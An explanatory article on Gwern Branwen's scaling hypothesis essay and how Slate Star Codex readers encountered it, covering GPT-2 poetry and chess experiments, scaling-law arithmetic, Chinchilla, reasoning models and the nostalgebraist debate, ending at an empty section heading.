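# Gwern Branwen, r/mlscaling and the scaling hypothesis among Slate Star Codex readers

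## Who is Gwern Branwen, and how did Slate Star Codex readers come to know his AI work?

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer and independent researcher who publishes long essays on his website, gwern.net. In AI he is best known for "The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay arguing that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, grow more intelligent mainly as their builders make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. The essay reached readers of Slate Star Codex (SSC), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that regularly discussed the future of AI. Many of them already knew Gwern's name from Alexander's posts in 2019 and early 2020 about his experiments with GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating program, and from the questions Gwern answered in the comments.

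AI is only one of his subjects. *Blog Posts*, the gwern.net list of his shorter pieces, has entries from 2024 and 2025 on Chinese AI, Borges and a film about sake brewing. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the transcript of an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Branwen says the main benefit of a pseudonym is that readers can't categorize the writer and dismiss him unread. They also can't retaliate. He agreed to the interview on condition that Patel publish no recording of him, so in the video version a friend of Patel's speaks Branwen's words from behind an avatar.

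Alexander started SSC in 2013 and wrote about psychiatry, social science, AI and many other subjects. He took the blog down in June 2020, saying that a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. The old posts later went back up, and in January 2021 he started a successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), on the newsletter site Substack. Readers of both blogs also talk on a Reddit forum, r/slatestarcodex.

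### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. To generate text, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to calculate those probabilities. Training sets the parameters by having the program predict the next token of a real text, measuring the error, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes.

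Loss is the measure of error. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero.

Gwern's write-up of his verse experiments, *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, gives figures for these terms. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on 40 gigabytes of text, but at first the company released only a small version with 117 million. Gwern continued training the small version on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Further training on a narrower body of text is called fine-tuning. After about an hour the average loss was 3.62, which means that the model gave the right token a probability of roughly one in 37 (a geometric average). Overnight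 the loss stuck at about 2.5. Gwern then cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, and the loss eventually fell to about 1.95, or one in seven. The training needed a few days on a consumer graphics card.

### Poetry and folk music

Alexander had already tried the unmodified GPT-2 on verse and got neither rhyme nor metre. He put this down to a fundamental limit, reasoning that a program that has never heard a sound surely can't derive rhythm from strings of letters. He took that back in Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), posted on 14 March. Gwern's retrained version had written a passage that Alexander judged to be perfect iambic pentameter, and he now thought the original hadn't had enough training data. The blog's readers therefore saw a confident claim about the limits of text prediction fail within weeks. The result wasn't evidence that larger models do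 better, because Gwern had changed the data while the network stayed at 117 million parameters.

The verse also got worse quickly. When prompted with Alexander Pope, who wrote in strict rhyming couplets, the program produced two good lines, followed by broken metre, invented words and repetition. Scott Alexander asked his readers why. One suggested that errors compound, because each slightly wrong line becomes part of the text the program has to continue. Gwern checked the corpus and found that much of the text under Pope was publishers' notices, editorial prose and Latin. That can't fully explain the decline, because Scott Alexander had seen the same problem in the public version, which had no poetry training.

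Another reader wanted to know the program's ten favourite poems. Gwern replied that GPT-2 estimates how likely a text is, not how good it is. One could pick out the ten poems it rates most probable, but those would be the ten most typical. Any judgement of quality therefore came from people picking through the output, so a striking poem in a blog post is weak evidence about the typical one. When OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November 2019, Gwern and his collaborator Shawn Presser retrained that too, and in *Crowdsourcing The Best GPT-2-1.5b Poetry* Gwern asked volunteers to help him sift a million words of the results.

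Gwern then turned to music and found a collection of tunes in ABC notation, which writes a score as ordinary text. GPT-2 produced folk songs from it. The *‘GPT-2’ directory* on gwern.net lists the write-up, "GPT-2 Folk Music", under Gwern's and Presser's names. When an SSC reader later asked about training on raw sound instead, Gwern replied that such models make convincing piano notes, but the music wanders because they work millisecond by millisecond and can't process a long stretch of the piece. Gwern said that models trained on ABC text produce clear melodies, themes and endings, but no sound.

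### The chess game

Alexander suggested the chess experiment. According to his Slate Star Codex post *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (6 January 2020), he asked Gwern in December 2019 whether GPT-2 could learn chess from written games. Millions of games are recorded in standard notation, where "e2e4" means that the pawn on e2 goes to e4. Given the moves so far, a model trained on these records should continue with the sort of move that the players in them would have made. Gwern passed the idea to Presser, who had a working version within a week. The program received only the list of moves, with no picture or description of the board, so the position of every piece was only implicit.

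Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, took White. The game was close until Black's thirteenth move. Alexander's knight had just attacked the black queen, and GPT-2 moved the queen to a5, where Alexander's queen captured it. A reader, ggreer, ran the game through a chess engine and explained the mistake. In many games, moving the black queen to a5 gives check because the white king is still on e1. Alexander had castled, and his queen was on e1 instead. His clumsy opening resembled a standard one, the Indian Game, and GPT-2 had answered with a move that suits that opening. Two moves later Alexander blundered a rook, but he won by checkmate on move 26.

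He concluded very little from this. In February 2019 he had argued, in a post called "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", that the program was a general pattern-recogniser whose inputs and outputs happened to be text. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a critical essay in The Gradient, mentioned SSC's coverage alongside The New Yorker's and The Economist's. The program's ability to handle chess fitted his thesis, but he declined to guess how far pattern-matching could go. He asked how impressed anyone should be that one system could handle verse, music and chess, and said he still didn't know.

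In one of the 182 comments on Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, Alexander described what amounted to an accidental control experiment. He had first loaded the program wrongly and played a version that made random moves, which was so bad that he told Gwern the project had failed. The real version moved threatened pieces out of danger and captured pieces he left undefended. A much stronger player, however, found that GPT-2 left threatened pieces where they stood. In a standard opening it reached move 12 with only a slight disadvantage, but after an odd first move such as pawn to g4, the game was effectively over by move 10 or 12. It also kept proposing illegal moves, which the surrounding program had to filter out. One commenter suggested testing it against programs that play a fixed series of plausible moves without ever learning what the opponent did. If GPT-2 couldn't beat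 those once the opening was over, most of its apparent skill would be due to the filter.

Another reader asked how well a network trained only on chess would have done. Nobody in the thread knew, and without that comparison the experiment can't show that GPT-2's earlier training on ordinary English prose helped it at chess.

Gwern thought GPT-2's main handicap was that it wasn't given the board position. It had no memory between moves, so it had to reconstruct the position from the full move history every time, which became harder as the game went on. He proposed putting the full position before each move in the training text, written in FEN, a compact notation that includes details such as castling rights. GPT-2 would then need only the current position to predict the next move. Presser was working on this when he broke off to build a playable version for Alexander.

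He also disputed a reader's claim that chess notation reveals the board's layout to GPT-2, because squares in the same column share a letter (a3, a7) and squares in the same row share a number. The reader proposed shuffling the labels and retraining to see whether play got worse, which would have settled the question, but neither of them ran the test. Gwern answered that GPT-2 processes text in chunks, so "a3" and "a7" might reach it as two unrelated numbers, and it would have to learn the layout either way.

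Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until September 2023, a machine-learning model had to be explicitly designed for games to play chess well. That month, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that was good at chess.

### Gwern in the comments

Gwern also answered readers on r/slatestarcodex. In the March 2019 discussion of the poetry post, someone asked whether GPT-2, if trained on both the King James Bible and programming texts, would blend the two styles or switch between them. Gwern expected it to switch. He had seen something similar in an image generator trained on photographs and anime faces, which kept the two almost entirely separate except for young women. He also offered to train a model on H. P. Lovecraft if someone supplied a few megabytes of clean text.

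His name appears in 27 ACX posts between July 2021 and January 2026, according to *Gwern*, a page in a machine-built index to the blog. The count covers mentions by Alexander or others, often with a link to an essay, and doesn't measure how often Gwern commented. Alexander singled out comments by Gwern on a wide range of subjects. Two became "comment of the week", one on whether China counts as successful and the other on a review about Marvel Comics. In a third, Gwern objected to the claim that a pet cat could not have caught COVID, and Alexander conceded that he had misquoted his source. Gwern also judged Alexander's bet that image generators would learn to draw complicated scenes correctly, and ruled that Alexander had won.

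One remark from the chess thread of January 2020 bears more directly on the scaling essay. A reader wondered whether GPT-2 could tell cats from dogs if the pictures were written out as text. Gwern replied that its window of 1,024 tokens was too small for anything beyond a thumbnail, but that attention, the core mechanism of GPT-2, which relates any part of the input to any other, was already doing well on images. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, in 2020, networks built only from attention took the image-classification record from convolutional networks, which are designed to treat neighbouring pixels as important. Google's Vision Transformer did roughly that in October. One of Gwern's reasons was the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit more compute end up beating methods built on human insight.

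### From doubt to belief about compute

He had not always thought so. In the mid-2000s, Branwen told Patel, he read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that AI would get nowhere until computers matched the brain's processing power, and that researchers would then find the right neural network. Branwen considered this magical thinking, because algorithms were hard and took deep insight, and buying a supercomputer would not produce them. He still kept reading the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg updated Moravec and Kurzweil's extrapolations and predicted a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025, and artificial general intelligence by 2030.

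Results persuaded him gradually, with no single moment of insight. DanNet and AlexNet, two image-recognition networks of the early 2010s that ran on graphics chips, made him ask whether they were isolated successes or the start of what Legg had forecast. He then watched datasets and models grow, researchers go from training on one graphics chip to two and then eight, and neural networks become capable of more tasks. GPT-2's ability to summarise text when prompted shook him further.

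Gwern called GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, "the crucial test". It was one of the largest jumps in scale in the history of neural networks, and it was not confined to a narrow task like Go. He reasoned that the paper should be unimpressive if scaling were bogus, but that the results had to be far better than GPT-2's if scaling worked. A page or two in, he saw a chart of few-shot learning, in which the model picked up new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, and concluded that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right.

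He gave this account four years later and may have simplified it. For instance, he credits GPT-1 with a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI had found in an earlier model. But his January 2020 comment on attention confirms that he was leaning towards compute before GPT-3 existed. He said others missed the trend because they believed, as he once had, that algorithms matter more than compute. Research papers encourage this belief, he said, by crediting insight for progress that really came from trial and error on ever larger machines. He wrote the essay out of anger at people on Twitter who took the GPT-3 paper as proof that scaling worked badly, because the model didn't set records on standard tests.

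## What does the scaling hypothesis essay argue, and has it held up?

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, in the months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and has kept editing it. The page has notes dated October 2020, December 2020 and October 2025, and cites some later research. The argument starts from the observation that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was still about what OpenAI's researchers had predicted from much smaller models.

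### GPT-3 stays on the curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published the prediction in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss follows a power law in the parameter count. Each doubling multiplies the loss by about 0.95, however large the model already is, as long as data and compute don't run short. Similar laws hold for data and compute. Models of the same size differed in loss by only a few percent, even when their depth and width were very different.

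*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the GPT-3 paper, extended the test with eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The power law held for another hundredfold increase in compute with hardly any deviation. This surprised Gwern, who had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought other companies' results showed the curve starting to bend.

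GPT-3's few-shot learning impressed Branwen more than its loss did. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples and 86% after a few fill-in-the-blank examples in its prompt. The previous record was 68%. The same examples made the smallest model almost 20% worse, so the ability to use them depended on the model's size.

Other results were weaker. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in its prompt, against 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task. It also struggled with ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Gwern replied that standard benchmarks miss what was new about GPT-3, and told readers to look at samples of its writing. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or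 recognises one it met in training. Gwern's claim that it had "learned to learn" goes further than their evidence.

### The blessings of scale

Gwern uses the phrase "blessings of scale" for the wider pattern that large networks trained on large, varied data are more stable and generalise better than small ones. In one of his examples, video game agents that train on a few hundred levels learn each level separately, but agents that train on thousands begin to cope with levels they have never seen.

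His explanation is tentative. He suggests that a big network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, and that those that memorise learn fastest. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a real procedure for addition would take up. But internet text contains more sums than a memorised table can hold, so with enough training the sub-model that actually adds predicts better and becomes dominant. Few-shot learning would arise the same way. The text contains countless slightly different tasks, and a general method for picking up tasks takes less capacity than learning each one separately. Brown and colleagues didn't test this account, and Gwern's forecasts don't depend on it, since they require only that the curve continue.

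### Why predicting text might require understanding

Gwern uses the pretraining thesis to explain why he expects a lower loss to produce intelligence, not just fluent text. He describes a model's progress in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter and space is lowers the loss to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together brings it below 3. At around 2, the model's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 it sounds human for a few sentences. He writes that people manage about 0.7. Gwern says these numbers are illustrative and come from watching small character-by-character models train.

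Each later improvement is tiny on average. In Gwern's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model with no grasp of gender has an even chance of guessing "he" or "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Errors of logic, such as a dead character who starts talking, are rarer still and add even less to the average. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit contain most of what people mean by intelligence. He asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted every text as well as a person could.

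He then gives reasons for doubt and admits that the thesis had never convinced him. It resembled schemes such as AIXI, which solve AI in theory but need impossible computers. Training might take more text than exists. Models might need to be unimaginably larger, or might need a different architecture to handle abstraction. They might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because its scaling curve hadn't bent and few-shot learning had appeared without anyone designing it in.

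This led him to the strong scaling hypothesis, that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed this view to OpenAI and the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. Under the weak hypothesis, researchers must find the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, and can then scale each one.

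### The arithmetic

Gwern took his formula from the GPT-3 paper:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here L is the loss per token and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give 1.24. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3, so he wrote that GPT-3 had halved it, and asked what a further 30% cut would bring. He said he didn't know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did.

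The halving comes from mixing units. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how many tokens the model is in effect choosing between, was about 10. Gwern took the base-2 logarithm of 10 and got 3.32 bits. But Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits), and the GPT-3 formula continues their curve. Their compute law gives 1.76 for GPT-3's budget, almost the same as the formula's 1.73, so the formula is almost certainly in nats too. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, which matches what their law for model size gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. Perplexity did nearly halve, from about 10 to 5.7.

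This makes Gwern's case for further scaling slightly stronger, because few-shot learning appeared with a smaller drop in loss than he thought. But it doesn't help predict which ability a given drop will bring.

A footnote estimates when a model might match humans at predicting text. Gwern found few measurements of human performance and guessed that GPT-3 made about twice a person's error, so he halved GPT-3's loss of 1.73 to get a human loss of 0.86. The formula predicts that loss at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, a trend OpenAI had reported, it would reach that amount in 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and added that most people expected the trend to break soon.

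Several of the steps are fragile:

- The exponent is so small that slight changes in it matter enormously. Halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute with an exponent of 0.048, but only about 375,000 times with 0.054, a value that Kaplan and colleagues derived from their other measurements.
- The comparisons behind "twice the error" are in perplexity, and Gwern applied the factor to loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity means subtracting 0.69 from its loss, which gives 1.04. The formula reaches 1.04 at roughly 40,000 times GPT-3's compute.
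- The doubling time was too short. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute updated on 5 November 2026, puts it at 5.2 months since 2020.

| Assumed human level | Loss (nats per token) | Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Year, doubling every 3.4 months | Year, doubling every 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of GPT-3's loss | 0.86 | 2.2 million | 2026 (Gwern rounded up to 2027) | 2029 |
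| Half of GPT-3's perplexity | 1.04 | about 40,000 | 2024 | 2027 |

The lower right cell matches Gwern's year, but only because two corrections cancel by coincidence. Both rows also depend on the curve continuing well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues, who discovered it, expected it to fail. They noted that language is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. They calculated that their laws would contradict each other at a loss of 1.7 and around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten or so, and GPT-3 was already close to that point.

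The essay's two human benchmarks, 0.7 bits per character and the footnote's 0.86 nats per token, don't agree either. Kaplan and colleagues' text averaged 4.3 characters per token, which makes the footnote's figure 0.29 bits per character. At the same rate, GPT-2's loss is 0.77 and GPT-3's is 0.58, already better than the human 0.7. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of other texts, and the essay quotes a range of 0.6 to 1.3. Still, nobody thought GPT-3 reasoned as well as a person, so the 0.7 figure can't mark the point at which a model understands what it reads, and the pretraining thesis has no usable target loss.

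In the footnote, Gwern also estimated the cost of a human-level model at about $10 trillion in 2020, and forecast that it would fall to about $1 billion by 2038 if better hardware and algorithms halved it every 16 months.

### Would Google and DeepMind follow?

About three months after GPT-3, Gwern asked why Google and DeepMind had nothing like it. They had the hardware, the money and the staff, he wrote, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Google Brain was too practical, and DeepMind would carry on building its brain modules for another decade or two. He expected both to refuse to admit their error until it was too late to overtake OpenAI. He also dismissed Facebook's AI laboratory as uninterested. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no new model had come near GPT-3, or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's older Turing-NLG. (He counted only dense models, which use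 all their parameters on every token.)

Gwern was right about those months but wrong soon afterwards. By March 2022 DeepMind had Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia had Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Epoch AI now lists Google DeepMind and Meta (formerly Facebook) among the leading developers whose compute it tracks. Gwern had judged the companies' beliefs from outside, and even if he judged them correctly, those beliefs changed easily once GPT-3 had shown that the method worked.

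The page's introduction still contains Gwern's failed forecast that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. Further down, he asks whether GPT-3 will start a race towards models 100 times larger that learn from text, video and images and act as agents on thousands of tasks, and in October 2025 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes."

### Chinchilla and the compute that followed

DeepMind then corrected OpenAI's scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute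 as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Kaplan and colleagues' advice had led to large models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Chinchilla had 16 times as many tokens per parameter as Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large language models of the time had been trained on far too little text for their size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the numbers and confidence intervals from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimation methods, but the rule of equal growth also rests on the other two.

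This weakens the essay's argument about size. Gwern anticipated models with trillions of parameters and guessed that some benchmarks would be beaten at 10 trillion, yet a model with 70 billion had now outperformed one over seven times its size. His formula holds up better because it is based on compute. It was too pessimistic, since it describes models that were trained on too little data for their size.

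The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Gwern's forecast of 100 to 1,000 times therefore came true. The trend he borrowed for the footnote did not hold, since doubling every 3.4 months would have meant about 300,000 times by then. A 2026 forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or about 4,000 times GPT-3. It projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028, or about 64,000 times, which would pass the 40,000 mark in the table but remain far short of 2.2 million.

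Nobody can use these runs to check the predicted loss of 1.24. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the numbers depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so losses from models with different vocabularies aren't comparable.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since September 2024, much of the progress has come from reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Whether this progress supports the strong scaling hypothesis depends on what counts as scaling.

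Simply enlarging the pretrained model had begun to look less rewarding. Headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, it used less because OpenAI had concentrated on the training after pretraining. A better model from a smaller training run is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the strong hypothesis. But Epoch AI counted only the final run. It thought GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, and it expected GPT-6 to return to a larger run.

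The philosopher Toby Ord has argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales badly. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he found that letting a model reason with 100 times the compute per answer typically brought the same gain as training it with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning, but he expected further increases to become impractical soon. Most future gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for pretraining once.

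Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, by an estimated factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. If this continues, long reasoning is expensive mainly for the newest abilities. The reply weakens Ord's economic conclusion more than his comparison, which would still mean that reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into ability.

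Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were training particular skills into their models, such as making slides the way a consultant would, and Patel took this as a sign that they expected the models to keep generalising poorly and learning badly on the job. If so, developers were adding abilities piece by piece, which is closer to the weak hypothesis. But a company may also train a skill directly just to sell it sooner, and Patel has since shortened his forecasts considerably.

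Epoch AI, on the other hand, writes that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale". Its index of model ability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The new method more than doubled the pace, and it builds on large pretrained networks. This is consistent with what Gwern wrote in 2020, when he described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks and imagined a pretrained model as the backbone of an agent that would practise thousands of tasks.

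The strong hypothesis has held up as a claim about compute, because general methods have kept producing new abilities as developers put more compute into them. But a larger network has not been enough on its own, and developers also had to change the balance of data and add a second kind of training. A shortage of text, one of Gwern's own reasons for doubt, is also becoming a practical problem. The forum post that projects a 64,000-fold increase by 2028 estimates that such a model would need 4.5 times more text than its developers could find.

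## How did the essay enter Slate Star Codex debates on AI timelines?

The essay's ideas mostly reached these debates indirectly. SSC readers first met Gwern's view of GPT-3 as one side of an argument with another blogger, and many then saw his samples of the model's writing. Alexander's later posts on AI timelines also treated compute as decisive but drew mainly on other people's work.

### Two trusted sources who disagreed

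OpenAI's GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020, and on 10 June Alexander published *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). He told readers that he wasn't an expert and would pass on questions he had seen elsewhere, especially from Gwern and from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who works with language models. Alexander broadly trusted both men on AI, but they disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 implied, and he said he didn't know enough to settle it.

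In *July 2020 News*, Gwern (2020) reported that he had considerably expanded the scaling essay. Alexander had taken SSC offline by then, so its readers had to argue about GPT-3 elsewhere.

### Why nostalgebraist was disappointed

In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", written in late May, nostalgebraist (2020) called the model just a bigger GPT-2. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance, because few people then knew what a much larger transformer could do. Since then other groups had trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and he learned little from another increase in size.

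Few-shot learning impressed nostalgebraist least. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but more examples added little. For the arithmetic tests, OpenAI put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and he asked what the fiftieth could convey that the forty-ninth hadn't. He was more interested in a test with invented words. One prompt defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used the word correctly in a sentence. It succeeded in all six trials, and he couldn't understand why OpenAI hadn't run more.

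When readers challenged the post, Nostalgebraist went through the paper's charts task by task. On many tasks, including most of the reading-comprehension tests, the few-shot curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and well below the scores of fine-tuned models. Other charts were too noisy to show a trend, though translation and a few more looked better. One reader thought sudden jumps at the largest sizes showed new abilities appearing, but Nostalgebraist looked again and thought they were noise.

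He returned to the subject in July 2021 and published the unfinished result that November. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he named Gwern among the people who argued that models like GPT could lead to human-level AI, and set out their argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text itself.
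3. A model at that limit would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough for each affordable increase in scale to make models noticeably more intelligent.

He accepted the first three. The fourth rested on GPT-3 being more intelligent than GPT-2, and he didn't think anyone had properly tested that. The abilities people cared about might also depend on removing the last bit of loss, which would take an absurd amount of compute. On most tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had learned far more than the tests showed, or the extra size had added very little.

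After reading tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes, he had the impression that larger models fail less often but just as badly. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. Gwern's essay had listed almost the same mistake among those that a lower loss should remove, so GPT-3 still fell short of the essay's own standard.

### Gwern's reply, and what later models showed

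Gwern replied angrily at first, without going through the charts. He compared nostalgebraist to a hostile peer reviewer and accused him of pretending not to know what the paper meant for AI.

Gwern's main answer was a page of samples, which he trusted more than benchmarks. Gwern (2020) argued in *GPT-3* that users have to teach the model a task through the prompt, so a badly written prompt can make it look incapable. He also roughly measured progress by how many poems he had to read to find a good one. He had to read a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five with GPT-3.

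Nostalgebraist replied that such a ratio shows how often a model fails but not why. A student who gets half of a maths test wrong probably hasn't learned half of the methods. A model with the same score might be able to use every method but fail at random, or because of how a question is worded. He also pointed out that someone who keeps improving a prompt contributes their own knowledge of language, so the result measures the person and the model together.

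Gwern and Nostalgebraist largely agreed about prompts, though. Nostalgebraist thought prompting vastly underestimates what a model can do, because the model is trained to continue text, including the mistakes a writer would make, rather than to perform as well as it can. He cited experiments by another blogger, janus, who tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on translating French into English. Without examples, GPT-3 often repeated the French or printed an empty line instead of translating. Once the prompt was clear enough, further examples didn't help. The experiments support Gwern's point about bad prompts but count against his claim that GPT-3 had learned to learn, at least in translation, where the examples only clarified the task for a model that could already translate.

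Some of nostalgebraist's claims needed correcting even before he published the draft. He had written that nobody knew how GPT models would compare with BERT under a fairer test. He then added that a March 2021 paper had found a way to tune prompts automatically, and that GPT models tested this way matched BERTs of similar size. He had also written that abilities almost never appear suddenly, but in early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, models began to solve two of the tasks quite abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

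In May 2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent" (Gwern 2022). Nostalgebraist's boldest forecast, that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, has clearly failed. In February 2026, Alexander cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that these systems could complete tasks that take people hours, in some cases close to a full day. But nostalgebraist was right that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 couldn't show in advance that larger models would gain such abilities.

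He had also expected people to keep preferring fine-tuned models to prompted ones. ChatGPT doesn't clearly confirm or refute this, because its users write prompts, but to a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Reddit in the summer of 2020

Gwern's samples spread more widely than his argument with nostalgebraist. He lists two threads about the page, both with the same title, one on r/slatestarcodex and one on r/MediaSynthesis, a forum for AI-generated art and text. In an archived thread that Gwern started, a graduate student in AI wrote that reading the page had made their estimate for human-level AI about 30 years earlier.

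This is probably one of the two threads, but the archived copy doesn't show which forum it came from, so the student may not have been an r/slatestarcodex reader. Another commenter asked which year the student now expected, but the student didn't answer. The commenters were also discussing poems and parodies, so the remark is evidence of the effect of the samples rather than the effect of the scaling argument.

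The same thread shows how much depended on choosing good samples. One reader admired "The Universe Is a Glitch", a poem in the voice of a dying superintelligence, and was amazed that GPT-3 had thought of such a subtext. Gwern asked whether GPT-3 could "mean" anything by it. He ran the same prompt again and got a flatter poem by a different imaginary author, then others about a tattoo and a Starbucks order. He preferred the imaginary author of "The Universe Is a Glitch".

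In July the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted *GPT-3, etc*, an email from a reader who linked to a comment in another r/slatestarcodex thread, which collected amazing things GPT-3 had done. The commenter had been playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure whose paid version ran on GPT-3, and reported that the program wrote code, taught pharmacology, composed poetry and translated between English, French and Chinese. The reader had expected artificial general intelligence in 20 to 50 years, but could now imagine textbooks dating its first, preliminary form to 2020 or 2021. The reader credited Alexander, not Gwern, with the idea that general intelligence might emerge from language. The blogger who posted the email had no opinion yet.

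AI Dungeon was weak evidence for such a large change of mind. Players could ask for another reply whenever they disliked one, and they tended to share the best results. Gwern links to a warning that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2. Nostalgebraist suspected a more general error, that people credit the first model they see with abilities smaller models already had. SSC's regular readers were less likely to make this error because they had followed GPT-2's poems and chess game.

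### Biological anchors

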